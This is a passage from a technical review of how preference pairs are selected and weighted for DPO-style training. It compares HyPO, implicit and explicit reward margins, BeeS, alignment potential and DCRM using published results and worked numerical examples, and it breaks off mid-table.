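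Their method, HyPO, changes the loss only for these pairs. It treats the reference model as if it gave both responses the same probability, so the policy's ranking determines the weight. In the example, this raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.73. With the same starting model and settings, HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO. A model judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons.

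DPO stops too early only if developers want the policy's own probabilities to rank the pair correctly. Under the original objective, a margin of 2 is right if 88% of annotators prefer the chosen response. The best policy would then still put the rejected response ahead by 1, because moving further would increase the divergence penalty more than the reward. HyPO's higher win rate is some evidence that correct ranking is a worthwhile goal, at least for these models and this judge.

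Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO pushes harder than DPO toward the wrong answer when the label is wrong and the reference model is right. HyPO can also push hard to offset a difference in length. In the worked example, the policy puts the rejected response ahead by 115, mostly because the chosen response has four times as many tokens. HyPO would give this pair a weight of almost exactly 1, compared with 0.27 under DPO.

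### How well implicit rewards generalize

A selector has to judge responses it never saw in training. Several studies had found that implicit rewards do this less accurately than ordinary reward models, which is surprising because developers can train both from the same language model, on the same pairs with the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Rafailov and colleagues had proved that log-ratios can represent the right rewards, so the problem must be in the rewards that training produces.

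One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task. Raising a response's reward also raises its probability, so the model would have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. A policy can give every correct answer an implicit reward δ higher than that of any incorrect answer, while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in 10²⁰ attempts, the trained policy could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still produce a correct answer less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

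An experiment confirmed that an implicit reward model can recognize correct answers that it can't generate. It used a puzzle whose correct answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. A 1-billion-parameter model used as an implicit reward model identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but generated no correct routes.

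Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact tokens in a response. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole text, which is often similar for texts with similar meanings, so training that raises the score of "Yes" tends to raise the score of "Sure" too. An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, and tokens that could fill the same place compete for probability, so raising the reward of "Yes" can lower the reward of "Sure".

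A simplified case with one-word answers shows the effect. Suppose training on a pair with "Yes" chosen and "No" rejected raises the model's logit for "Yes" by 1 and lowers its logit for "No" by 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.73 | +0.60 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.40 |
| Sure | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.40 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.40 |

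Training makes "Sure" less likely, although it means the same as the chosen answer. "Nope" becomes less likely by exactly the same amount, so the margin between the two stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that this margin stays at zero throughout training when responses have one token and the internal representations stay fixed. Under these conditions, an implicit reward model ranks unseen answers no better than chance, while an ordinary reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are suitable.

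The effect was even stronger in an experiment without those restrictions. Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that express agreement and four rejected ones that express disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models also ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Having so few responses made it unusually easy to memorize their wording. The result therefore shows that the failure can occur, but not how common it is.

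More realistic tests gave less extreme results. The researchers trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then tested them on new pairs from the same dataset and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Ordinary reward models were generally more accurate on all of these. On mathematics and code, which differ from the training data in subject, implicit reward models did as well or better. When they trained on mathematics instead, the two types were about equally accurate on new problems from the same source, and the implicit ones again did comparatively well on unfamiliar subjects. The better choice may therefore depend on whether new data differ from the training data mainly in wording or in subject.

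Qi and colleagues argue that implicit rewards stay aligned with the policy as it changes, while a separate reward model can become outdated. This advantage applies when developers score a policy's new responses during training. It doesn't apply to a frozen selector like the one Qi and colleagues use, which is as separate from the model in training as any reward model. The argument also doesn't address sensitivity to wording, which developers could test by paraphrasing both responses in a sample of pairs and checking whether the margin keeps its sign and approximate size.

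Most of these results concern only which response gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues also compared the size of the margins, after dividing them by the standard deviation of each model's rewards to put them on a common scale. Ordinary reward models consistently produced larger margins. Larger margins may help reinforcement learning, but we can't tell whether they are more accurate without known quality gaps to compare them with.

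## Where the measures disagree and how they are combined

Different measures often rank the same pairs differently. For UltraFeedback and several other datasets, Deng and colleagues plotted the margin from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model against the implicit reward margin from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The correlation was weak. Pairs with a large positive implicit margin had reward-model margins ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. Implicit margins from two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, were strongly correlated. The paper gives scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so the exact strength of these relationships is unknown.

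The agreement between the two Llama models doesn't show that either is accurate. They belong to the same family and learned preferences in the same way, so they may share errors, such as favoring long answers. Suppose three measures each equal the true gap plus an error with the same variance as the gap. If the reward model's error is independent of the others, its margin has a correlation of 0.5 with each implicit margin. If the errors of the two implicit margins have a correlation of 0.9, the margins have a correlation of 0.95. Yet all three measures are equally accurate, each with a correlation of 0.71 with the true gap.

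### Training on the pairs that each measure picks

To compare the measures, Deng and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs at a time from three datasets, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on them with DPO, and had GPT-4 judge its answers. For each measure, they removed extreme outliers and then tried the pairs with the most positive gaps, those with gaps near zero, and those with the most negative gaps. The table gives win rates in percent. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, and Helpful and Harmless is Anthropic's dialogue data. The difficulty-score gap is the chosen response's instruction-following-difficulty score minus the rejected one's. BeeS, their own method, combines the reward-model and implicit margins.

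| Training data | TL;DR | Helpful and Harmless | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random pairs | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |
| Reward-model margin, most positive | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Reward-model margin, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Reward-model margin, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
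| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Difficulty-score gap, most positive | 1.75 | 11.25 | 72.05 |
| Difficulty-score gap, near zero | 41.25 | 90.00 | 83.60 |
| Difficulty-score gap, most negative | 55.25 | 64.50 | 54.53 |
| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |

Every measure, used alone, fails on at least one dataset. Choosing the pairs with the largest reward-model margins worked well on TL;DR and UltraFeedback, but on Helpful and Harmless it did 2 points worse than choosing at random. With 400 test prompts, that difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the reward model may have been no worse than random selection. It was clearly worse than the implicit margin, which reached 92.25%. On TL;DR, however, the implicit margin's top pairs produced a model almost 16 points worse than random pairs did.

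Whether positive or negative difficulty-score gaps are more useful depends on the dataset. Pairs with the most negative gaps worked far better than those with the most positive gaps on TL;DR and on Helpful and Harmless, but worse on UltraFeedback. A positive gap means that the prompt helps predict the chosen response less than it helps predict the rejected one. On TL;DR, where a good summary should depend heavily on the post, training on such pairs may have taught the model to ignore the post, which would explain its win rate of 1.75%.

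Deng and colleagues conclude that only strongly negative implicit margins consistently identify harmful pairs. But the pairs with the most negative reward-model margins also did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, by 14.5 points even on Helpful and Harmless. The implicit margin's advantage is that the pairs with the most negative implicit margins did much worse still on that dataset.

The full-dataset results need more caution. Every run made two passes over its data, so a model trained on all 93,000 TL;DR pairs received about 46 times as many updates as one trained on 2,000. Its low score could come from overtraining as well as from bad pairs, so random subsets of equal size are the fairer baseline. Each subset also had only one training run, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs.

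### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreements are only about scale. Deng and colleagues leave β out of their implicit margins, so a pair with a margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1 would have a margin of 5 under their formula. A developer who kept only pairs with margins above 1 would keep this pair if β were left out and drop it if β were included. Scale cannot explain the differences in sign in the UltraFeedback scatter plots, because multiplying a margin by a positive constant does not change its sign.

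Noise can change a margin's sign, and it lowers the correlations between all measures. The noise should shrink when a developer averages several reward models with independent errors or retrains the selector on different pairs. Deng and colleagues took pairs made from the responses that one reward model scored highest and lowest, then rescored them with a second reward model that did about equally well on RewardBench. Many of the pairs were ambiguous by the second model's scores. Some disagreement is expected, because choosing the largest of several margins also selects for the first model's errors.

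A measure can be unreliable on datasets that are unfamiliar to the model computing it, which is how Deng and colleagues explain the Skywork model's poor result on Helpful and Harmless. But training on a dataset does not guarantee reliability there. The selector behind the implicit margins had trained on 2,000 pairs from each dataset it scored, including TL;DR, where the pairs it ranked highest were worse than random ones. The practical check is to compare each measure with a few hundred trusted labels from the dataset in question, rather than with a general benchmark.

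The remaining disagreements would persist even if every measure were exact, because they measure different quantities. In pair A, where the doses differ in one digit, a reward model that can multiply should produce a large margin, but the implicit margin is small if the selector already favored the correct dose before preference training. Both margins can be right, and averaging them would estimate neither quantity.

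How to combine two measures depends on why they disagree. If both estimate the same thing with independent noise, a developer can pool them. If one estimates how good the chosen response is and the other estimates how well the policy already separates the pair, it makes more sense to subtract one from the other.

### BeeS: multiplying probabilities

BeeS, short for Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection, combines the margins. Deng and colleagues justify selecting large margins with an argument about noisy labels. Suppose the true score difference is 2, but an outside error adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. The preference probabilities are then σ(5) = 0.993 and σ(−1) = 0.269, which average 0.631. A model fitted to these labels would learn a difference of only log(0.631/0.369) = 0.54. They call this parameter shrinkage. Keeping only the pairs with large observed margins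 mostly keeps those where the error was positive, which raises the fitted difference. In this example it would rise to 5, so selection can overshoot the true value of 2, and their argument provides no rule for how strict the selection should be.

The method first converts each margin m into a probability that the label is right, then combines the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

p = (m − L) / (U − L), with m limited to the range from L to U

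combined probability = (p₁ × p₂) / [p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)]

Deng and colleagues set L to −2 and choose U near the top of the observed range, typically so that fewer than 30 pairs exceed it. With U = 8, for example, each probability is (m + 2)/10.

| Reward-model margin | Implicit margin | Separate probabilities | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.37 |
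| 7 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.06 |

These numbers are useful for ranking but not calibrated. When both measures rate the two responses equally, the label should have even odds, yet the formula gives it 6%. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the straight-line conversion is an approximation. They use it because estimating real probabilities would require better labels than they have.

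They describe the rule as strict, meaning that a low margin from any one source should move a pair down the ranking, but it does not always do so. In the table, a pair with margins of 7 and 1 ranks above a pair with margins of 4 and 4, because one source close to certainty counts for more than two moderately confident ones. The formula favors pairs with balanced margins only when the probabilities are below a half, as they usually will be with U far above most of the margins. They also recommend a cutoff high enough to exclude pairs with negative margins.

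#### Are the errors independent?

Bayes' rule takes this simple form only if the two measures' errors are independent once we know which response is better. Suppose each measure picks the better response 80% of the time. With independent errors, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right 64/68, or 94%, of the time, as the formula predicts. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are right on 72% of pairs and both are wrong on 12%, so when they agree they are right only 86% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they are right 80% of the time when they agree, the same as one measure alone.

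Deng and colleagues assume independence without testing it. The weak correlation between their two margins suggests that the measures share few large errors, but also little signal. Two accurate measures with independent errors should still be correlated, since both track the true gap. To test independence directly, a developer would use trusted labels to compare the share of pairs on which both measures are wrong with the product of their separate error rates. Long chosen responses would be a good place to look for shared errors, because reward models and DPO-trained models can both favor length.

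Dependence distorts the combined probability most when a developer adds several similar selectors. Suppose the reward model gives a label a probability of 0.2 and a 3-billion-parameter selector gives it 0.75. The combined probability is 0.43. If a 1-billion-parameter selector with nearly identical errors also gives it 0.75, the result rises to 0.69, although the second selector adds almost no new evidence. Because the two sizes are strongly correlated, the smaller selector can replace the larger one to save compute, but it can't serve as independent evidence alongside it.

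#### How much combining adds

BeeS was best or close to best on all three datasets in the 2,000-pair comparison. It had a large lead over both of its components only on TL;DR, where it reached 83.25% against 66.25% for the reward-model margin. A second experiment used 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of the data, to train 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. In its second dataset, each pair contains the responses that another reward model scored highest and lowest out of five from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent.

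| Model and dataset | Random | Reward-model margin | Implicit margin | BeeS | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, UltraFeedback | 12.33 | 16.61 | 19.33 | 19.53 | 17.32 |
| Instruction-tuned, UltraFeedback | 22.74 | 26.28 | 29.71 | 30.03 | 28.64 |
| Base model, Llama responses | 11.58 | 21.11 | 18.88 | 21.67 | 19.92 |
| Instruction-tuned, Llama responses | 31.51 | 35.10 | 33.71 | 36.36 | 32.31 |

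BeeS beat the better single measure by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, which is within the sampling error for a benchmark of 805 prompts. But the better single measure was the implicit margin on UltraFeedback and the reward-model margin on the Llama responses. The combination is useful mainly because a developer doesn't have to know in advance which measure will work.

On other models, Deng and colleagues compared BeeS only with training on the full dataset. Its advantage in length-controlled win rate ranged from 8 points for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to 0.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also tried BeeS in repeated training, where the policy generates new pairs each round. Keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round raised the instruction-tuned Llama's result after three rounds from 44.51% to 48.49%.

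The BeeS paper also supports its selection method by showing that the implicit margin grows fastest during training on BeeS subsets. This is weak support, because the margin can also grow large while the model gets worse. In the paper's appendix, a Mistral model was trained at β = 0.01 on pairs with large margins. Its log-probabilities fell from about −400 to −1,400 for chosen responses and from about −600 to −4,600 for rejected ones, so its implicit margin grew by 0.01 × (4,000 − 1,000) = 30. The model sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and win rates in these low-β runs dropped by more than 10 points. Mostly mislabeled pairs also lowered the training loss about as quickly as good pairs did.

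### Alignment potential: subtracting what the policy knows

Two recommendations for selecting preference data seem to conflict. One is to choose pairs with large reward-model margins, because the chosen response is probably much better. The other, supported by Yang and colleagues, is to choose pairs with small implicit margins, because the policy has not yet learned to separate them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question about whether tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same. The reward model scores the chosen answer 6.9 points higher, and the policy already favors it by 6.3. Selecting for large reward-model margins would keep this pair, while selecting for small implicit margins would discard it.

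Their solution starts from the derivation of DPO, in which a perfectly trained policy has an implicit margin equal to the true reward difference. The distance still to go is then the true difference minus the current implicit margin. With a reward model standing in for the unknown true reward, and r̂ for the policy's implicit reward, this gives:

remaining distance = [r(chosen) − r(rejected)] − [r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)]

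For the tabasco pair the distance is 6.9 − 6.3, or 0.6, so there is little left to learn. Huang and colleagues then change the formula to guard against wrong labels:

alignment potential = |r(chosen) − r(rejected)| − |r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)|

The mislabelled pair from their training data shows why. Its prompt contains the plot of a film, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and says to reply "No answer" if the plot doesn't include the answer. It doesn't, but the reward model gave "Impis" 11.2 and the correct reply 5.0, a margin of 6.2 for the wrong answer. The policy's implicit rewards were −8.9 and −3.4, a margin of −5.5. Without absolute values, the result is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, almost seven times the dataset's average, so the pair would be among the first that a developer selected. With absolute values, it is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

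To test the change more widely, Huang and colleagues took the top 10% of pairs under each formula and had GPT-4 judge a sample of 1,000 pairs. GPT-4's judgments matched the labels more often for pairs selected by the formula with absolute values. This supports their explanation, although the test did not include pairs selected by the reward-model margin alone.

#### When the policy is wrong

The absolute values hide whether the reward model and the policy prefer the same response. Suppose the reward model correctly favors the 180 mg dose in pair A by 6.2, while the policy favors 480 mg by 5.5. The alignment potential is 0.7, the same as for the Zulu pair, but here the label is right and the policy has a dangerous preference that training should correct. If the policy had no preference between the two doses, the potential would be 6.2. The formula therefore selects pairs on which the policy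 has little preference and passes over those on which it strongly prefers the wrong response.

The harm from dropping pairs where the policy and the label disagree depends on how often the policy is wrong. The 2,000-pair experiments suggest that the label is often wrong, since training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave results far below random selection on all three datasets. But those margins came from a selector with some preference training, whereas Huang and colleagues use the model that is about to be trained. A developer could send the pairs with the strongest disagreement to a human or a third model instead of dropping them all.

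In another example from Huang and colleagues, both responses accept an invitation to play a word game. The reward model favors the chosen response by 0.7, and the policy favors the rejected one by 0.8. They describe the policy's preferences as already aligned with the data, but the two margins are similar in size and opposite in sign. The mistake is harmless here because the responses are almost equally good.

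The absolute value around the reward-model margin has no effect on their data, because a reward model assigned the labels and its margin is never negative. On human-labelled data, it could make the ranking worse. If the reward model scores the rejected response 6 points above the chosen one and the policy's margin is zero, the alignment potential is 6, and the pair goes to the top of the list despite its disputed label.

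#### From the formula to practice

Because DPO's implicit margins are all zero before training, Huang and colleagues use SimPO's length-normalized reward instead. They therefore subtract the absolute perplexity gap, not the quantity in the derivation. This also complicates the Zulu example. "Impis" is a rare word and makes up the entire answer, so its average log-probability is low, while the correct reply is a fluent sentence of common words. The correct reply's higher reward may reflect this fluency rather than any recognition that the plot lacks an answer.

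The two margins also need a common scale. Huang and colleagues divide each by its standard deviation over the dataset, then multiply the policy's margin by a weight α. Suppose one pair has scaled margins of 3 (reward model) and 1 (policy), and another has 2 and 0.5. With α = 1 their potentials are 2 and 1.5, so the first pair ranks higher, but with α = 2.5 they are 0.5 and 0.75, and the second pair ranks higher. Huang and colleagues used weights from 0.5 to 5 in their experiments and list the need to tune α as a limitation.

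According to a theorem in the paper, always training on the pair with the largest remaining distance takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. In a small simulation, it was about six times as fast. However, the theorem assumes that the true rewards are known and uses the distance without the protective absolute values. With a faulty reward model, the same procedure would select pairs like the Zulu example first.

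The main evidence for alignment potential comes from experiments by Huang and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. Alignment potential did better than either margin alone and beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate. They also tested it in eva, a method that has a model rewrite prompts to create more training data. Eva usually selects pairs by reward-model margin. Using alignment potential instead raised Llama's win rate from 39.97% to 42.82% with DPO and from 41.12% to 43.76% with SimPO. Gemma gained only 0.56 points with DPO and 0.07 with SimPO.

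BeeS and alignment potential can lead to opposite decisions about the same pair. The next table shows both measures for three invented pairs, with U = 8 for BeeS and no rescaling for alignment potential.

| Reward-model margin | Implicit margin | BeeS | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

BeeS and alignment potential both reject the pair whose label is in strong dispute, but they disagree about the other two. BeeS takes its implicit margin from a small model with some preference training and uses it as a second check on the label, so a large positive margin favors selecting the pair. Alignment potential takes the margin from the policy, where a large value means that the policy has little to learn from the pair. A developer who mixed up the two models could select for the wrong property.

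### DCRM: dividing by distance

Neither combination considers how much of the difference between two responses is about quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, show why this matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on pairs in which Gemma 2 9B always supplied the chosen response and the weaker Mistral 7B the rejected one. The trained model used more emojis and bold text, which were more common in the chosen responses. Its raw win rate fell from 10.43% to 8.99%, although its length-controlled rate rose slightly, from 12.57% to 13.26%. In a second test, the chosen responses were human solutions to school mathematics problems and the rejected ones were the model's own. The model's accuracy fell from 23.88% to 18.20%, and it wrote repetitive sentences with meaningless calculations.

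Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), estimates what share of the difference is worth learning:

DCRM = (σ(m) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here m is the reward-model margin, e is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their total log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator is zero when the reward model scores both responses equally and negative when it scores the rejected response higher.

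In the table, pair A has a margin of 3 from a reward model that can multiply. Pair B, the two correct explanations of why the sky is blue, has an assumed edit distance of 150 and a margin of 1.5, because the reward model scores the longer answer higher.

| | Pair A, reference model can multiply | Pair A, reference model cannot multiply | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(m) − 0.5 | 0.453 | 0.453 | 0.318 |
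| Edit distance, e | 1 | 1 | 150 |
| Log-probability difference, p | 4.5 | 0 | 56 |
| DCRM | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.0015 |

Unlike the perplexity gap, DCRM scores the dangerous pair far higher than the trivial one. It also scores pair A higher when the reference model cannot multiply, which is when training on the pair would help most. The result still depends on the reward model. If the reward model fails to detect the digit, pair A's margin and DCRM are both zero, and pair A ranks below pair B.

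Because pair A's responses are almost identical, a margin of 0.05 in the right direction would lift it above pair B. This sensitivity to small margins also makes DCRM vulnerable to noise. Suppose two responses differ only by one synonym, their log-probabilities differ by 0.1, and a random scoring error produces a margin of 0.1. Their DCRM would be 0.012, about eight times that of pair B, even though the difference between them is not worth learning.

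The formula also adds and compares quantities in different units. Huang and Goyal leave the two distances unscaled because they consider them similar in size, but in their main datasets the average edit distance is 2 to 13 times the average log-probability difference. Their reward model's average margins are only 0.01 to 0.04. The logistic function is nearly linear in this range, so doubling the margin doubles the numerator. Margins of 3 and 6 would give numerators of 0.453 and 0.498, so the size of the margin would hardly matter.

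To test DCRM, Huang and Goyal built datasets from the UltraFeedback prompts in different ways and trained three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on them. A dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the resulting gain in length-controlled win rate, compared with −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for log-probability difference and 0.43 for the reward-model margin. DCRM was therefore only slightly more informative than log-probability difference alone. Its correlation with gains was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations.

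These correlations compare whole datasets, which also differed in who wrote the responses, so they don't establish that DCRM ranks individual pairs correctly. One data point is also uncertain, because the paper gives two length-controlled win rates, 10.31% and 17.79%, for the same Llama 3.2 model and dataset. The model started at 14.15%, so it is unclear whether training lowered or raised its win rate.

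Huang and Goyal tested DCRM more directly by selecting the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the usual pair of highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With five of the model's own responses per prompt, this raised the length-controlled win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 22.80% to 24.77%, but Llama 2's rate barely changed (22.36% to 22.41%). They suspect that Llama 2's responses are so similar that the usual pairs were already near the best available.

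Gains looked larger when the two responses came from different models, but the original dataset in that setting had only one response from each model, while DCRM selected from a larger pool. A fairer baseline is the pair with the largest reward-model margin in that same pool. DCRM's advantage over this baseline was 0.6 points for Llama 2, 1.7 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 2.8 for Llama 3.2.

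Huang and Goyal also removed one part of the formula at a time, using Llama 2 and its own responses. Without the log-probability difference, the length-controlled win rate was 22.1%. Without the edit distance, it rose to 24.04%, although the Arena-Hard score fell from 16.07% to 14.61%. Removing the reward-model margin left a rule that picks the most similar responses, and the win rate dropped to 14.81%, only about 2 points above the untrained starting model.

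## Whether large or small gaps make better training data

Published advice conflicts on whether to train on pairs with large or small gaps. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that pairs with very small gaps produced the weakest models. Qi and colleagues trained on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward margins and got better results than with the full dataset in most of their DPO comparisons. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, concluded that the gap matters much less than the quality of the chosen response. Much of the conflict arises because these studies measured different kinds of gap or changed something else along with the gap.

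### The case for large gaps

One argument for large gaps is that pairs with large gaps are more often labeled correctly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators pick the worse response 27% of the time when the true gap is 1 and 5% of the time when it is 3. Wrong labels cancel out right ones, and every label has a weight of 0.5 at the start of DPO training, so the average push toward the better response is 0.5 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.23 for a gap of 1 and 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45 for a gap of 3. By this count, one pair with a gap of 3 provides about as much push as two pairs with a gap of 1. But the calculation uses the true gap, and an estimated gap can also be large because the scorer made a large mistake.

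The other argument for large gaps is that they make it clear what to learn, but this assumes that the policy hasn't already learned it. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the UltraFeedback pairs with the largest rating gaps. In one, a user asks how many chloroplasts hyenas have. The chosen response, rated 10, explains that animals have none, and the rejected response, rated 2, says they have around 100. The label is certainly right, but a policy that would never give the rejected answer has little to learn from the pair.

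Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on 5,000 random pairs from each. Win rates fell as the gaps got smaller. However, the groups probably also differed in the quality of their chosen responses. On a scale of 1 to 10, a gap of 8 requires a chosen response rated at least 9, while a gap of 0.5 can occur between two bad responses.

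### Chosen quality as a confounder

Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two influences. For each prompt, they used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to sort five responses into tiers called best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO on different combinations of tiers. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent, averaged over three runs. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

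| Chosen and rejected tiers | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best over high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. The 10.7 points overstate the effect of chosen quality, because improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the gap. It is fairer to compare pairs that are one tier apart. Training with the best response chosen and the high one rejected scored 7.8 points higher than training with the low response chosen and the worst one rejected.

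Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend as the rejected response gets worse. That is true of Open Assistant 2, but on UltraFeedback the win rate and the scores on a knowledge test and an instruction-following test all rose with each drop in the rejected response's quality. The gap itself seems to have had a small effect there.

In a second experiment on UltraFeedback, they controlled the reward-model scores more closely. Each row of the next table compares two datasets.

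| Change | Average chosen score | Average gap | Win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, large gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 | 8.7 |
| Better chosen responses, small gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 | 7.1 |
| Worse rejected responses only | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 | 1.4 |
| Worse rejected responses only | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 | 0.8 |

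The changes in score differ in size, so the gains in win rate are easier to compare per point of score. The gain is still clearly larger for chosen quality than for the gap. A one-point increase in the chosen score came with a gain of 2.3 to 4.0 points in win rate, while a one-point increase in the gap came with a gain of 0.3 to 0.9 points.

Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from a larger gap at constant chosen quality. But the average chosen scores in those comparisons differ by 1.44 and 0.58 points, so part of the gain probably comes from better chosen responses. The datasets may also differ in some other way. Training on a dataset with a chosen score of −2.98 and a gap of 3.54 gave results 3.8 points higher than training on one with a chosen score of −3.56 and a gap of 4.51. At the rates above, the 0.58 difference in chosen quality would explain at most 2.3 of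 those 3.8 points.

Good responses can't make up for the lack of a quality gap. Pang and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings, either both high or both low. Llama 3's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.73% to 2.68% with the high-rated pairs and 2.88% with the low-rated pairs. Mistral 7B's rose from 2.39% to 4.20% and 3.27%, respectively.

### How bad the rejected response should be

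Xiao and colleagues varied the rejected response over a much wider range. They drew 200 samples per prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they picked the highest- and lowest-scoring samples and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven positions give 21 pairs. They built a dataset from each pair and trained four models on each dataset, 84 in total.

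The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives the length-controlled win rates of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters when the chosen response was always the highest-scoring sample.

| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.09% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.27% |
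| Mean | 48.21% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.32% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.42% |

With the chosen response held fixed, the size of the gap can matter a great deal, but only at the extremes. When the rejected response falls between the mean and two standard deviations below it, the win rate varies by less than a point. This fits the small effects that Pan and colleagues found, if their gaps fell in a similar middle range. It also explains why small gaps give such poor results in some experiments and barely matter in others.

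The drop at the lowest score matters in practice because developers often pair the highest-scoring sample with the lowest. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since these pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They also argue from theory that the learning signal fades as the number of samples, n, grows. Assuming normally distributed scores, they approximate the expected difference between the highest and lowest as 2σ√(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation, and put this difference into the DPO loss. But the DPO loss depends on the policy's implicit margin, which is zero for every pair at the start of training, whatever the reward model's scores. A simpler possible explanation is that the worst of 400 samples is often a rare failure, such as a response that breaks off, and that the policy gains little by learning to avoid it.

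Their recipe is to reject the worst of five random samples and choose the best of as many as the developer's budget allows. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores, it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below, but the results in the table change little across that range. Three of the four models improved steadily as the number of samples for the chosen response rose from 5 to 200, and the fourth declined slightly at the end.

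### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training a model on preference pairs can help even when both responses are worse than the model's own, so the quality of the chosen response does not always matter most. They hypothesize that the model can learn from the difference between the two responses.

They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models that human voters rate near or above Llama 3.2 3B, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. In a separate test, they used the 8-billion-parameter model's own responses and those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. Both tests measured the average score on eight benchmarks.

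| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Imitating the weak chosen responses | 56.1 |
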